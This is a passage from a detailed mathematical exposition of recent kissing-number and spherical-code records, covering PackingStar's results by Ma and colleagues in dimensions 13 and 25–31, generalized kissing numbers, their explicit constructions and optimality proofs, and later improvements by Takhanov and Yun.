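- (0, 0, −1, 0, 1, 1, 1), (0, 1, 1, −1, 0, 0, −1), (0, −1, 0, 1, −1, −1, 0)
- (0, 1, 0, 1, −1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, −1, −1), (0, −1, −1, −1, 0, 0, 1)
- (0, −1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0, −1, 1, −1, 0), (0, 0, −1, 0, −1, 1, −1)

The vectors in each row add up to zero and have equal length, so any two of them have a cosine of −1/2. Repeatedly shifting all the entries one place to the right, with the last entry moving to the front, gives seven triangles per row and 42 in all.

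The list has 16 vectors with four nonzero entries. Shifting each one until those entries are in places 1, 4, 6 and 7 gives each of the 16 possible sign patterns once, which confirms that every vector appears exactly once. Unlike PackingStar's division, this one contains some hexagons, because the first two rows are opposites.

### The size of the advance

In dimensions 25 to 28, PackingStar raised the records by less than 0.1 per cent. The gains look small as percentages of the whole configuration because the Leech shell alone provides 196,560 spheres, more than 80 per cent of the total in every dimension. As a percentage of the spheres beyond that number, the gain is about 2 per cent in dimensions 25 to 28 and in dimension 30, 10 per cent in dimension 29, and 15 per cent in dimension 31.

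The 2016 paper added 8, 32, 64, 180, 342, 976 and 2,002 spheres in dimensions 25 to 31. PackingStar added the same number in dimension 25, more in dimensions 26, 27, 29 and 31, and fewer in dimensions 28 and 30. The 2011 record in dimension 31 was a much larger improvement, adding 28,180 spheres, or about 14 per cent, to the 1982 record. Cohn and Li's 2024 gains in dimensions 17 to 21 were between 3.5 and 12 per cent, all larger than PackingStar's best percentage gain.

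Ma and colleagues write that PackingStar "does not simply instantiate the previous Leech-lattice template" and that it found new construction forms. In their supplement, however, they state the 2011 construction as a proposition and derive the new totals from the same lifting, with larger subsets, better divisions and the extra spheres.

The 2011 theorem already covers the new divisions, because it allows any division of the lifting directions into parts with cosines of at most −1/2. Cohn and colleagues wrote that they did not know the best way to apply it. PackingStar's division into 42 triangles is a better way, and it accounts for most of the gain in dimension 31. Only the auxiliary configuration, which supplies 280 of the 7,422 extra spheres, goes beyond the theorem.

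The early version of the paper also calls the new template "what appears to be the optimal construction form along this path". For the lifting directions in use, the weight is indeed the highest possible in six of the seven dimensions. The exception is dimension 27, where PackingStar kept the old division, with a weight of 7, although four triangles would give 8. Using four of PackingStar's own subsets and the same twelve auxiliary spheres, Yang and colleagues obtained

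196,560 + 8 × 496 + 12 = 200,540

spheres, 496 more than PackingStar's 200,044. They also proved that no other assignment of subsets to these twelve directions can do better unless some subset has more than 496 vectors. With that division, PackingStar's gain in dimension 27 would have been 564 spheres instead of 68.

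## Dimension 13: a larger rational arrangement, but not a new record

In dimension 13, PackingStar found several arrangements of 1,146 spheres in which every cosine is rational. The previous best rational arrangement had 1,130. The record without this restriction was already 1,154, so the lower bound for K(13) did not change.

| Spheres | Year | Cosines | Standing at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
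| 1,130 | 1971 | all rational | former rational record |
| 1,146 | 2025 | all rational | rational record |
| 1,154 | 1999 | some irrational | overall record |

In the abstract of the early version, Ma and colleagues announce "the first breakthrough beyond rational structures from 1971 in 13 dimensions". A reader who misses the word "rational" will conclude that nobody had improved the bound in dimension 13 for 54 years, although it rose by 24 in 1999. The body of the paper does include both numbers. It is also unclear how hard the rational record was to beat. The usual record tables list only overall bounds, so after 1999 a rational arrangement of 1,140 spheres would not have appeared in them, and few people may have looked for one.

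The revised paper gives the overall record as 1,154 in a reference table but as 1,152 in its discussion of the new arrangement. The correct number is 1,154. Takhanov and Yun credit it to Zinoviev and Ericson (1999), *New Lower Bounds for Contact Numbers in Small Dimensions*. It also appears in the 2026 revision of Cohn and Li and in *A survey on the kissing numbers* (2015), whose table is current to July 2012. Both numbers exceed 1,146, so the error does not affect the comparison.

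### What rational cosines offer

Rational cosines allow an exact check and also connect an arrangement to a lattice. The cosines here are multiples of 1/4, so if each vector has squared length 4, all the inner products are whole numbers. Adding and subtracting the vectors in every possible way gives points whose inner products are also whole numbers. Any two different points are therefore at least distance 1 apart, so together they form a lattice. With irrational cosines, the sums can get arbitrarily close together.

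Ma and colleagues also suggest that rational arrangements could make encoding and decoding more efficient in communications, but they do not test this.

### From a matrix to a recipe

Dimension 13 was one of the problems where the Corrector mattered most. When the team removed the Corrector, the search improved quickly at first and then stalled at smaller arrangements.

The search produced a Gram matrix with 1,146 rows and no explanation of its structure. Ma and colleagues sorted the rows by their cosine counts, which gave groups of 896, 112, 84 and 54 vectors. The group of 84 spans seven dimensions, and the group of 54 spans the six dimensions perpendicular to those.

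Each of the other 1,008 vectors has half its squared length in each of the two spaces. Their projections onto the six-dimensional space fall on 72 directions, with 14 vectors on each. These directions form the root system E₆, the best known kissing configuration in six dimensions. In the seven-dimensional space, the projections fall on the 126 directions of E₇, with eight vectors on each.

Ma and colleagues used this pattern to derive a general construction, which they call the fiber tensor product. It divides two kissing configurations into blocks, pairs the blocks, and adds two sets of vectors called caps.

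### Nine blocks in each root system

Within a block, any two vectors must be at least 90 degrees apart. The E₇ coordinates used above for dimension 31 divide the vectors into nine blocks of 14. Each vector in these coordinates has either one entry of 2 or −2, or four entries of 1 or −1.

The first block contains the 14 vectors with a single nonzero entry, which point both ways along seven perpendicular axes. The second contains (−1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1), its six other cyclic shifts, and the opposites of all seven. Any two of the seven shifts are both nonzero in two positions, where the products of their entries are 1 and −1, so the two vectors are perpendicular.

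Changing the signs of the second block's vectors in places 1, 3, 6 and 7 gives a third block, and the six other cyclic shifts of these places give the remaining six. No vector appears twice, so the nine blocks of 14 contain all 126 vectors. According to Ma and colleagues, there are 960 ways to divide E₇ into blocks of this kind.

The blocks of E₆ come from the same list. The 72 vectors of E₇ that are perpendicular to u = (0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0) form a copy of E₆ in six dimensions.

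Each block of 14 keeps exactly eight vectors. The vector u has squared length 3, and its inner product with any vector of E₇ is 0, 2 or −2. The vectors of E₇ have length 2 in these coordinates, so u has component 0, 1 or −1 along each of a block's seven axes. The squares of these components add up to 3, so exactly three are nonzero. The other four axes are perpendicular to u, and each contains two of the block's vectors. Ma and colleagues prove the same fact using finite geometry.

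### Pairing the blocks

Now scale all the vectors to length 1 and pair each of the nine E₆ blocks with a different E₇ block. For every x in an E₆ block and every x′ in its partner, form the vector (x, x′)/√2. It has length 1 and lies in 6 + 7 = 13 dimensions. There are 9 × 8 × 14 = 1,008 of these product vectors.

The cosine between (x, x′)/√2 and (y, y′)/√2 is the average of ⟨x, y⟩ and ⟨x′, y′⟩. There are three cases:

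| Pair of product vectors | Largest possible cosine |
|---|---|
| x ≠ y and x′ ≠ y′ | (1/2 + 1/2)/2 = 1/2 |
| x = y and x′ ≠ y′ | (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2 |
| x ≠ y and x′ = y′ | (0 + 1)/2 = 1/2 |

The first case uses the kissing condition in E₆ and E₇. In the other two, the vectors share a component, so both come from the same pair of blocks. Their other components therefore lie in the same block and have a cosine of at most 0.

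Leech lifting averages two cosines in much the same way, but its weights are unequal, so the limits are 1/4 and −1/2 instead of both being 0.

Each product vector touches 98 others. Twelve of these have the same x, six have the same x′, and 80 differ in both components.

The proof does not depend on which E₆ block goes with which E₇ block, so all 9! = 362,880 pairings give valid arrangements, though many are rotations or reflections of one another.

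### Adding the caps

The caps are two kissing configurations, one in the six-dimensional space and the other in the seven-dimensional space. The two are perpendicular, so only their angles with the product vectors need checking. A cap vector (t, 0) has cosine ⟨x, t⟩/√2 with a product vector, which is at most 1/2 exactly when ⟨x, t⟩ ≤ 1/√2. Every cap vector must therefore be at least 45 degrees from every root in its own space.

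In seven dimensions, the cap consists of the 84 vectors with two entries equal to ±1/√2 and zeros elsewhere. Their cosines with the E₇ roots are 0, ±1/(2√2) and ±1/√2, so they meet the condition exactly.

The cap in six dimensions is easier to describe with three complex coordinates in place of six real ones. Let ω be the complex number of length 1 at an angle of 120 degrees, and let a, b and c each be 0, 1 or 2. E₆ then consists of

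- 54 vectors ±(ωᵃ, ωᵇ, ωᶜ)/√3
- 18 vectors with one entry ±iωᵃ and zeros elsewhere.

The cap consists of the 54 vectors ±(iωᵃ, −iωᵇ, 0)/√2, with the zero in any of the three places. Ma and colleagues identify it as the dual configuration of E₆. The factor i turns every complex coordinate by 90 degrees, which makes all the cap's cosines with the product vectors multiples of 1/4. Without this factor, the cap's largest cosine with a root would be about 0.612. The spheres would still fit, but some cosines with the product vectors would be √3/4, which is irrational.

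In the team's cosine counts, each of the 54 vectors touches 122 others, of which 10 are in the cap and 112 are product vectors. This agrees with the turned position, since in the unturned position each would touch only the 10 in the cap.

The total is 9·8·14 + 54 + 84 = 1,146.

Nine more cap vectors would have beaten the overall record of 1,154. The best known kissing configuration in six dimensions has 72 vectors, and if a copy of it met the 45-degree condition, the total would be 1,164. Ma and colleagues found no caps larger than 54 and 84 that work with these root systems, but they do not prove that none exist.

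### Arrangements with few opposite pairs

The arrangement just described contains the opposite of every vector in it. PackingStar also found another type of arrangement, which doesn't contain the opposite of any of its 1,008 product vectors.

This type divides E₆ into eight blocks of nine vectors. Each block consists of three equilateral triangles in mutually perpendicular planes, so the cosines between its vectors are −1/2 and 0. In the complex coordinates, the 18 vectors with one nonzero entry form two blocks, one for each sign. The other 54 form six blocks, one for each combination of sign and remainder when a + b + c is divided by 3. Ma and colleagues count 17,920 ways to divide E₆ into eight such blocks.

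These blocks pair with eight of the nine E₇ blocks, leaving out the ninth. The same caps still fit, so the total is again 8·9·14 + 54 + 84 = 1,146.

The opposite of (x, x′)/√2 is not in the arrangement, because −x and −x′ do not come from partner blocks. The vector −x′ is in the same E₇ block as x′, but −x has the other sign and is in a different E₆ block from x. With the caps given above, the only opposite pairs are therefore the 69 within the caps, compared with 573 in the first type. A new cosine, −3/4, also appears, for example when x and y belong to the same triangle and y′ = −x′, since the average of −1/2 and −1 is −3/4.

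Each product vector still touches 98 others. In the early version, Ma and colleagues call such a structure "extremely rare" and say it has no known analogue among earlier kissing configurations. The structure cannot be the full set of shortest vectors of a lattice, because those always come in opposite pairs.

Some further variants combine the first type of product vectors with caps that lack some opposites. Others are also divided into six and seven dimensions but do not come from pairing blocks, so the fiber tensor product does not account for every arrangement of this size.

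### The same recipe in dimensions 12, 14 and 16

Ma and colleagues show that the recipe also gives known arrangements in other dimensions. In each case below, the two configurations are the same size, and each lies in a space of half the arrangement's dimension.

| Dimension | Vectors in each configuration | Blocks | Total with caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 60 | 5 of 12 | 5·12·12 + 60 + 60 = 840 |
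| 14 | 126 | 9 of 14 | 9·14·14 + 84 + 84 = 1,932 |
| 16 | 240 | 15 of 16 | 15·16·16 + 240 + 240 = 4,320 |

In dimension 12, the 60 vectors are those in six dimensions with two entries equal to 1 or −1 and zeros elsewhere, before scaling. They divide into five blocks of 12, like the rounds of a tournament in which each of six players meets every other once. Each round has three games, and each game corresponds to a pair of positions for the nonzero entries, which gives four vectors.

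Ma and colleagues write that the caps in dimensions 12 and 16 are the configurations themselves. However, the caps must be rotated copies, because an unrotated copy would have a cosine of 1 with the original. In the usual coordinates, grouping the coordinates in pairs and rotating each pair by 45 degrees is enough.

The totals for dimensions 14 and 16 equal the best known lower bounds. In dimension 12, the record is now 841. Takhanov and Yun explain that the 841-sphere arrangement can be understood as a deformed arrangement of 840 spheres with room for one more. A similar deformation in dimension 13 would have to make room for nine more spheres to set an overall record.

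The new arrangement in dimension 13 is close to a slice of the one in dimension 14. If we keep only the vectors whose first seven coordinates are perpendicular to u, the product part shrinks from 1,764 vectors to 1,008. One cap keeps all 84 of its vectors, but the other keeps only 30. This leaves 1,122 vectors, eight fewer than the rational record set in 1971. Replacing those 30 with the 54 vectors of the six-dimensional cap raises the total to 1,146.

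## New bounds for spheres that touch two, three or four others

PackingStar's other seven bounds are for generalized kissing numbers K(n, α), where the limit on the cosines is α instead of 1/2. The new bounds are for α = 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, which correspond to spheres that touch two, three and four mutually touching spheres at once, respectively.

### Touching several spheres at once

Put two unit balls in contact in three-dimensional space. A third unit ball that touches both has its centre at distance 2 from each of their centres, so it lies on a circle of radius √3 around the point of contact. Two such centres, √3x and √3y for unit vectors x and y, are at least 2 apart when

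3(2 − 2⟨x, y⟩) ≥ 4,

which means ⟨x, y⟩ ≤ 1/3. The balls must therefore be at least 70.5 degrees apart around the circle. Five fit and six do not, so K(2, 1/3) = 5.

The balls in this example are three-dimensional, although n is 2. In general, if k unit spheres all touch one another, their centres span k − 1 dimensions. Any sphere that touches all k has its centre on a sphere of squared radius 2(k + 1)/k in the remaining n dimensions. The same calculation shows that the cosines are at most 1/(k + 1).

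| Mutually touching spheres | α | Smallest angle | Dimension of the surrounding space |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 60° | n |
| 2 | 1/3 | 70.5° | n + 1 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 75.5° | n + 2 |
| 4 | 1/5 | 78.5° | n + 3 |

The 24-dimensional Leech shell gives two large examples. Each of its 196,560 outer spheres touches 4,600 others, which also touch the central sphere, so K(23, 1/3) is at least 4,600. If two outer spheres touch each other, 891 others touch both of them and the central sphere, so K(22, 1/4) is at least 891.

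### The seven new values

Ma and colleagues compare their results with bounds from four sources. Thomas Ericson and Victor Zinoviev published five of the old bounds, one in a 1995 paper and four in their 2001 book on spherical codes, which are sets of points on a sphere chosen to be far apart. Mikhail Ganzhinov and Patric Östergård published the old bound for K(14, 1/3) in 2024, and the one for K(12, 1/4) comes from the 2024 archive of Cohn's table of spherical codes.

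| n | α | Surrounding dimension | Old bound | Year of source | PackingStar | Gain in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1/3 | 15 | 240 | 2024 | 252 | 5.0 |
| 17 | 1/3 | 18 | 546 | 2001 | 578 | 5.9 |
| 18 | 1/3 | 19 | 672 | 2001 | 704 | 4.8 |
| 12 | 1/4 | 14 | 79 | 2024 | 81 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 1/4 | 22 | 378 | 2001 | 405 | 7.1 |
| 21 | 1/4 | 23 | 554 | 1995 | 567 | 2.3 |
| 22 | 1/5 | 25 | 338 | 2001 | 352 | 4.1 |

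Ma and colleagues write that several of the 15 bounds they improved had stood for more than 30 years. But apart from the 1971 rational record, the oldest source they cite for any of the 15 is the 1995 paper.

Most of these gains are larger in percentage terms than those in dimensions 25 to 31, but the old values had probably received less attention. Cohn's table of spherical codes covers roughly 30,000 combinations of dimension and number of points, and presumably few of them have had their own research paper, the way dimensions 25 to 31 did in 2016.

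The new bound for K(22, 1/5) comes from 352 vectors that mathematicians already knew, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. The vectors lie along 176 equiangular lines, meaning lines through the origin that all meet at the same angle. Each line contributes two opposite vectors, and the cosines between vectors are −1, −1/5 and 1/5. Nobody had recorded the bound this set gives, so the official value remained 338.

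Ma and colleagues write that the standard databases now include all their results. One of the seven may already be out of date. A list in their revised supplement marks the 81-vector code in dimension 12 as not optimal for its largest cosine, and if that is correct, someone has fitted more than 81 vectors. The main text still gives 81 as the best known value, and neither it nor the supplement describes a larger code.

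### 252 vectors in dimension 14

The new bound for K(14, 1/3) uses the same nine blocks of E₇ as the rational arrangement in dimension 13. E₇ is scaled so that its 126 vectors have length 1. Each block has 14 of these vectors, and any two vectors in a block are perpendicular or opposite.

Split the 14 dimensions into two groups of seven. Let eᵢ be the unit vector along axis i in the first group, and assign a different E₇ block to each of these seven axes, leaving two blocks unused. There are two kinds of vector:

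- 56 vectors (a, 0), where a has entries 1/√3 or −1/√3 in places 2, 3 and 5, or in a cyclic shift of these places, and zeros elsewhere
- 196 vectors (±eᵢ/√3, √(2/3) x), where x is in the block assigned to axis i.

The first kind has seven sets of places and eight choices of signs. The second has seven axes, two signs and 14 vectors in each block. The total is

56 + 7 × 2 × 14 = 252.

Any two different sets of three places share exactly one place, which leaves five cases to check:

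| Pair of vectors | Largest possible cosine |
|---|---|
| Two of the first kind | 1/3 |
| One of each kind | (1/√3)(1/√3) = 1/3 |
| Second kind, same axis and same sign | 1/3 + (2/3) × 0 = 1/3 |
| Second kind, same axis and opposite signs | −1/3 + 2/3 = 1/3 |
| Second kind, different axes | 0 + (2/3)(1/2) = 1/3 |

In the fourth case, the largest cosine occurs when both vectors have the same x. The fifth case uses the ordinary kissing condition in E₇.

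PackingStar found codes of this size, but the short explanation seems to have come from a mathematician, because Ma and colleagues call it "Cohn's construction". They enumerated by computer all 181,440 ways to assign seven of the nine blocks to the axes and found only three different codes, up to rotation and reflection. PackingStar also found codes of 252 vectors that do not follow this recipe. In these codes, some vectors have no opposite, and some pairs of vectors have cosine −2/3.

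### 578 vectors in dimension 17, and 867 in dimension 18

The bound for K(17, 1/3) uses two copies of the 16-dimensional set of 288 vectors that Cohn and colleagues lifted in 2011. Cohn, de Laat and Leijenhorst (2024) proved in *Optimality of spherical codes via exact semidefinite programming bounds* that this set is the best possible code of 288 points in 16 dimensions and is unique up to rotation and reflection.

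Call the two copies A and B, and add a 17th dimension. The code consists of

- the vectors (√(8/9) a, 1/3) for every a in A
- the vectors (√(8/9) b, −1/3) for every b in B
- the two poles, (0, 1) and (0, −1).

Two vectors in the same layer have a cosine of at most (8/9)(1/4) + 1/9 = 1/3. Each pole has a cosine of 1/3 with the vectors in the nearer layer and −1/3 with those in the other. For vectors in different layers, the cosine is (8/9)⟨a, b⟩ − 1/9, which is at most 1/3 exactly when ⟨a, b⟩ ≤ 1/2. The construction therefore works whenever A and B together form an ordinary kissing configuration of 576 spheres in dimension 16. The total is 2 × 288 + 2 = 578.

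Suitable pairs exist inside the best known kissing configuration in dimension 16, the 4,320 shortest vectors of the Barnes–Wall lattice. Ma and colleagues proved by computer that this configuration contains up to 12 copies of the 288-vector set with no vectors in common, and any two of these copies form a suitable pair. PackingStar found four different codes of 578 vectors, and the most symmetric one comes from a pair of this kind.

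Ma and colleagues also report a follow-up code of 867 points in dimension 18, with a largest cosine of 5/14. They say it was built using patterns and blocks found by PackingStar and beat the best code in Cohn's table. They do not name the new code's discoverer or its construction. Because 5/14 lies between 1/3 and 1/2, the code does not correspond to spheres touching a whole number of others.

The number suggests a construction, since 867 = 3 × 288 + 3. Take three of the 12 disjoint copies and add two dimensions instead of one. Let t₁, t₂ and t₃ be the corners of an equilateral triangle in the new plane, and lift each a in copy j to

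(√(6/7) a, √(1/7) tⱼ).

Two vectors from the same copy have a cosine of at most (6/7)(1/4) + 1/7 = 5/14, and two from different copies have a cosine of at most (6/7)(1/2) − (1/7)(1/2) = 5/14. The three vectors (0, −tⱼ) can be added without exceeding this bound, for a total of 867.

The plane has room for four extra vectors. If the triangle's corners are at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, the extra vectors can go at 25, 95, 180 and 280 degrees. Their largest cosine with one another or with a lifted vector is about 0.343, below the limit of 0.357, so this version has 868 points.

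### Slices of known codes

Each of the other five values is the size of a slice of a known code, meaning the set of the code's vectors that lie in a chosen subspace. The most symmetric version of the 704-vector code in dimension 18 is a slice of the 4,600-vector code in dimension 23. The 352-vector code in dimension 22 is a slice of a 552-vector code in dimension 23. The codes with 81, 405 and 567 vectors each have at least one version that is a slice of the 891-vector code in dimension 22.

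PackingStar found these codes with its matrix game, and Ma and colleagues worked out the connections afterwards. For α = 1/4, the codes form a chain that starts with the Schläfli code, a set of 27 unit vectors in six dimensions with cosines −1/2 and 1/4.

The step from 27 to 81 is a multiplication. Take every vector x of the Schläfli code and every corner t of an equilateral triangle in the plane, and list all 12 products of a coordinate of x with a coordinate of t. This gives 27 × 3 = 81 vectors in 6 × 2 = 12 dimensions. The cosine between two of them is the product of the cosine in the Schläfli code and the cosine in the triangle:

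| | Same Schläfli vector | Schläfli cosine −1/2 | Schläfli cosine 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Same corner** | 1 | −1/2 | 1/4 |
| **Different corners** | −1/2 | 1/4 | −1/8 |

The only cosines between different vectors are therefore −1/2, −1/8 and 1/4. PackingStar found at least 31 different codes with 81 vectors and these cosines. This one has the most symmetries, 311,040.

The next steps can be counted inside the 891-vector code, whose slices include codes of 243 vectors in dimension 18. Two of these codes that share a suitable set of 81 vectors together contain 243 + 243 − 81 = 405 vectors and span 20 dimensions. The other 486 vectors of the 891-vector code split into three sets of 162. Adding one of these sets to the 405 vectors gives the code of 567 in dimension 21, and adding all three gives the 891-vector code. PackingStar found more than one code of 405 vectors, but in its search only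 the most symmetric one extended to 567.

Ma and colleagues then searched deliberately for regular slices of codes derived from the Leech shell and filled any gaps with extra vectors. This gave 25 more lower bounds for other cosine limits, none of which are among the 15 improvements attributed to PackingStar. In dimension 20 with α = 3/10, for example, the bound rose from 641 to 840. Such large gains from slices of well-known codes are further evidence that many of the old bounds were far from the best possible.

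### What the optimality theorems prove

Ma and colleagues prove that 81, 405, 567 and 352 are the largest possible numbers of vectors in their dimensions if the cosine between any two distinct vectors comes from a fixed list. The list is −1/2, −1/8 and 1/4 for 81, 405 and 567, and −1, −1/5 and 1/5 for 352. They prove no such theorem for the codes of 252, 578 and 704 vectors.

The proofs use the bound N ≤ f(1)/c₀ from the linear programming method that settled the kissing number in dimension 24. Here c₀ is the constant term in the Gegenbauer expansion of the polynomial f. It equals the average of f(t) when t is one coordinate of a random unit vector in n dimensions. The average of t² is 1/n, and the averages of t and t³ are zero.

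For the chain, the polynomial is

p(t) = (t − 1/4)(t + 1/8)(t + 1/2) = t³ + (3/8)t² − (3/32)t − 1/64.

It is zero at all three cosines on the list. Its average is 3/(8n) − 1/64 = (24 − n)/(64n), and p(1) = 81/64. Since its other coefficients in the expansion are positive for n below 24, the bound is

N ≤ 81n/(24 − n).

This gives exactly 81 for n = 12, 405 for n = 20 and 567 for n = 21.

For the 352 vectors, the polynomial (t + 1)(t² − 1/25) works. Its average in dimension 22 is 1/22 − 1/25 = 3/550, and its value at 1 is 48/25. Dividing the value at 1 by the average gives 352.

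The restriction to a list matters because both polynomials are positive at some cosines that K(n, α) allows. For instance, p is 1/64 at t = −1/4, so a code that contains this cosine could have more vectors than the bound permits.

The same formula shows that the maximum size of a code restricted to three cosines can be a poor guide to the unrestricted maximum. It gives 135 in dimension 15 and 243 in dimension 18, and codes of both sizes exist. Each is the largest possible with the three cosines, but a larger code exists with other cosines. Ma and colleagues mark both as not optimal for α = 1/4 in the list that casts doubt on the 81-vector record.

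| n | Maximum with cosines −1/2, −1/8 and 1/4 | Is it also the best known for α = 1/4? |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 81 | yes in the main text, no in the supplement |
| 15 | 135 | no |
| 18 | 243 | no |
| 20 | 405 | yes |
| 21 | 567 | yes |
| 22 | 891 | yes, and proved optimal |

Ma and colleagues suggest that their record codes may also be optimal without the restriction, because the codes are symmetric and the same cosines recur. The codes in dimensions 15 and 18 also have those cosines, so the recurrence is weak evidence.

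In dimension 22, another natural list of cosines for α = 1/5 is −3/5, −1/5 and 1/5. Linear programming allows at most 371 vectors with these cosines. Following the exact calculations of Cohn, de Laat and Leijenhorst, Ma and colleagues lowered the limit to 336 with semidefinite programming, a stronger method that considers triples of vectors as well as pairs. A code with this list therefore cannot reach 352 vectors.

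### A 78-dimensional code for the group Fi₂₂

The largest code in the paper has 142,155 vectors in 78 dimensions, with cosines of at most 1/4. Ma and colleagues attribute it to human analysis of PackingStar's data, not to PackingStar itself. The code has no earlier bound to compare against and is not one of the 15 improvements.

They found the number by extending the chain. The 891-vector code contains 693 copies of the 27-vector Schläfli code, so each of its vectors lies in 693 × 27 / 891 = 21 copies. The way these copies overlap is connected with a finite group called Fi₂₁. The next group in the family, Fi₂₂, acts in a similar way on 3,510 objects, each related to 693 others.

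Ma and colleagues therefore imagined a larger code made of 3,510 overlapping copies of the 891-vector code. Each copy would meet 693 others, sharing a different one of its Schläfli codes with each. A vector would then lie in its own copy and 21 others, which makes 22 in all. Counting the vectors copy by copy gives

3,510 × 891 / 22 = 142,155.

Published tables of finite groups already listed an action of Fi₂₂ on exactly 142,155 objects. Giving each object its own axis in a 142,155-dimensional space turns the objects into vectors, and the group permutes the axes. Projecting the axes onto a 78-dimensional subspace that the group maps to itself, then scaling to length 1, gives the code, whose cosines are −1/2, −5/16, −1/8, 1/16 and 1/4. Ma and colleagues describe it as the first explicit spherical code for Fi₂₂. Its slices include the 891-vector code and the most symmetric codes in the chain.

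Every vector in the code has a cosine of −1/2 with exactly 154 others. Ma and colleagues prove that no code in 78 dimensions with these five cosines can be larger if each vector has at least 154 such partners. Their polynomial has a constant term of 1 and is zero at every cosine on the list except −1/2, where it is −1,701. Its value at 1 is 404,109. For a code of N vectors, the sum over all ordered pairs is at least N². Each vector contributes 404,109 when paired with itself and at most −1,701 × 154 when paired with the others, so

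N ≤ 404,109 − 154 × 1,701 = 142,155.

Without the condition on partners, this argument would give only 404,109. Ma and colleagues found gaps in the code that are wide enough for further vectors, so K(78, 1/4) is greater than 142,155.

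## How the records in dimensions 25 to 31 were passed in 2026

In September 2026, Takhanov and Yun raised all seven of PackingStar's records, by a total of 15 spheres. They moved some of PackingStar's spheres and fitted new ones into the gaps. Configurations made public by the end of that month beat PackingStar's record by more than 500 spheres in dimension 25 and more than 1,500 in dimension 27. These larger gains came from replacing PackingStar's lifted subsets altogether.

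### Turning the lifted block

In PackingStar's configurations, no lifted or auxiliary sphere touches an unlifted one. The largest cosine between the two groups is 1/√6, or about 0.408.

Takhanov and Yun rotate the lifted and auxiliary vectors as one rigid block while the unlifted vectors stay in place. Angles within the block do not change, so only the cosines between the block and the unlifted vectors need checking. If a rotation moves every unit vector by a distance of at most δ, no cosine between a rotated vector and a fixed one changes by more than δ, so any rotation with δ up to 1/2 − 1/√6, or about 0.092, is safe. This allows a turn of about 5.3 degrees, and larger turns may also work.

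A gap in the configuration can lie between spheres from the block and unlifted spheres. Turning the block changes the shape of the gap and may make it wide enough for another sphere. Takhanov and Yun's program searches for the rotation and the new vector together. It tries to minimise the largest cosine between the new vector and any of the others, and succeeds if this falls to 1/2 or less. At each step it solves a linear approximation of the problem and moves only a limited distance, because the approximation is accurate only nearby.

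In dimensions 26, 27 and 28 the program found room for two opposite vectors, and in dimension 29 for one:

- 198,550 + 2 = 198,552 in dimension 26
- 200,044 + 2 = 200,046 in dimension 27
- 204,520 + 2 = 204,522 in dimension 28
- 209,496 + 1 = 209,497 in dimension 29

In all four dimensions, the program turned the block until it almost touched the unlifted spheres. The new spheres have more room, with their nearest neighbours 60.6 to 62.7 degrees away. The same search found no suitable gap in dimensions 25, 30 and 31, but this does not rule one out.

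### Room for both poles in dimension 25

In dimension 25, each vector x in the lifted subset has two lifted copies, (√(1 − h²) x, h) and (√(1 − h²) x, −h). PackingStar used the standard lifting height, h = 1/√3, or about 0.577. When vectors are lifted in opposite pairs, as here, any height from 1/2 to 1/√3 works. Takhanov and Yun choose a height that lets them add the two poles, (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point along the new dimension.

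A pole has cosine h with every lifted vector on its side, so the poles fit only if h is at most 1/2. In the permitted range, only h = 1/2 meets this condition.

| Pair of vectors | Largest cosine at height 1/√3 | Largest cosine at height 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of the same x | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Different x, same side | 1/2 | 7/16 |
| Different x, opposite sides | −1/6 | −1/16 |
| A lifted vector and an unlifted one | 0.408 | 0.433 |
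| A lifted vector and the nearer pole | 0.577 (too close) | 1/2 |

PackingStar's subset of 496 vectors leaves 196,064 unlifted vectors and gives 992 lifted ones, so the total with the poles is

196,064 + 992 + 2 = 197,058.

The argument does not depend on the size of the subset. The same change would have raised the 2016 record of Kallal and colleagues from 197,048 to 197,050 without any computer search.

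### Dimensions 30 and 31

In dimension 31, Takhanov and Yun rotate only the seven new coordinates of the lifted vectors and leave the auxiliary vectors in place. This changes only the cosines between lifted and auxiliary vectors.

The new spheres go above holes in the auxiliary configuration, a copy of E₇ whose deepest holes lie in 56 directions. A deepest hole v has cosine 1/√3 with the nearest auxiliary vectors. For each hole and each unit vector u in the 24 old dimensions, there are two candidates for new vectors:

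(u/2, √3 v/2) and (−u/2, √3 v/2).

The new vectors have cosine 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2 with each other. Their cosine with an unlifted vector is at most 1/2, because their component in the old dimensions has length 1/2. Their cosine with an auxiliary vector is at most (√3/2)(1/√3) = 1/2. Therefore, only the lifted vectors can have a cosine above 1/2 with them. The search found a rotation, two opposite holes and a suitable u for each hole. This adds four spheres, for a total of 238,354.

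Candidates above different holes always fit together, because the cosine between two of these holes is at most 1/3, so the cosine between the candidates is at most (3/4)(1/3) + 1/4 = 1/2. If all 56 holes could be used at once, they would add 112 spheres.

Neither kind of rotation was enough alone in dimension 30, so Takhanov and Yun combined them. They first rotated the six new coordinates of the lifted vectors, which separated those vectors from the auxiliary ones. Then they rotated all the lifted vectors together in 30 dimensions, by up to about 15 degrees.

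That is much larger than the turn that is always safe. But a lifted and an unlifted vector can come too close only if their components in the Leech shell have cosine 1/2. For every other such pair, the cosine starts at 0.204 or less and cannot rise above 0.464. The auxiliary vectors stay in place during this turn, so a lifted vector could also come too close to one of them. Takhanov and Yun checked both groups of at-risk pairs by computer. After the turn, the configuration had room for two more spheres, opposite each other, for a total of 220,442.

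All seven configurations keep PackingStar's subsets of 496 vectors. The configurations in dimensions 26 to 31 also keep its lifting directions, the way it divides them, and its auxiliary spheres. The configuration in dimension 27 therefore still has 494 fewer spheres than the 200,540 obtained by dividing the directions into four triangles and using the same subsets.

### Lifting towards points outside the Leech shell

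Lifting in opposite pairs at height 1/2 works for any set of vectors with pairwise cosines of at most 1/3. The pairwise cosines in PackingStar's subset stay below this limit, at 1/4 or less, because the Leech shell has no cosines between 1/4 and 1/2.

Yang and colleagues found that each lifted sphere in the resulting configuration touches only the other copy of the same vector and the nearer pole. Each pair of copies can therefore shift sideways a little, independently of the other pairs.

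Alexey Kravatskiy's GitHub repository, *Kissing numbers: new lower bounds in dimensions 18 through 96*, contains a configuration of 197,579 spheres in dimension 25. The configuration lifts vectors that do not point exactly towards members of the shell. Yang and colleagues described its structure and used it as their starting point.

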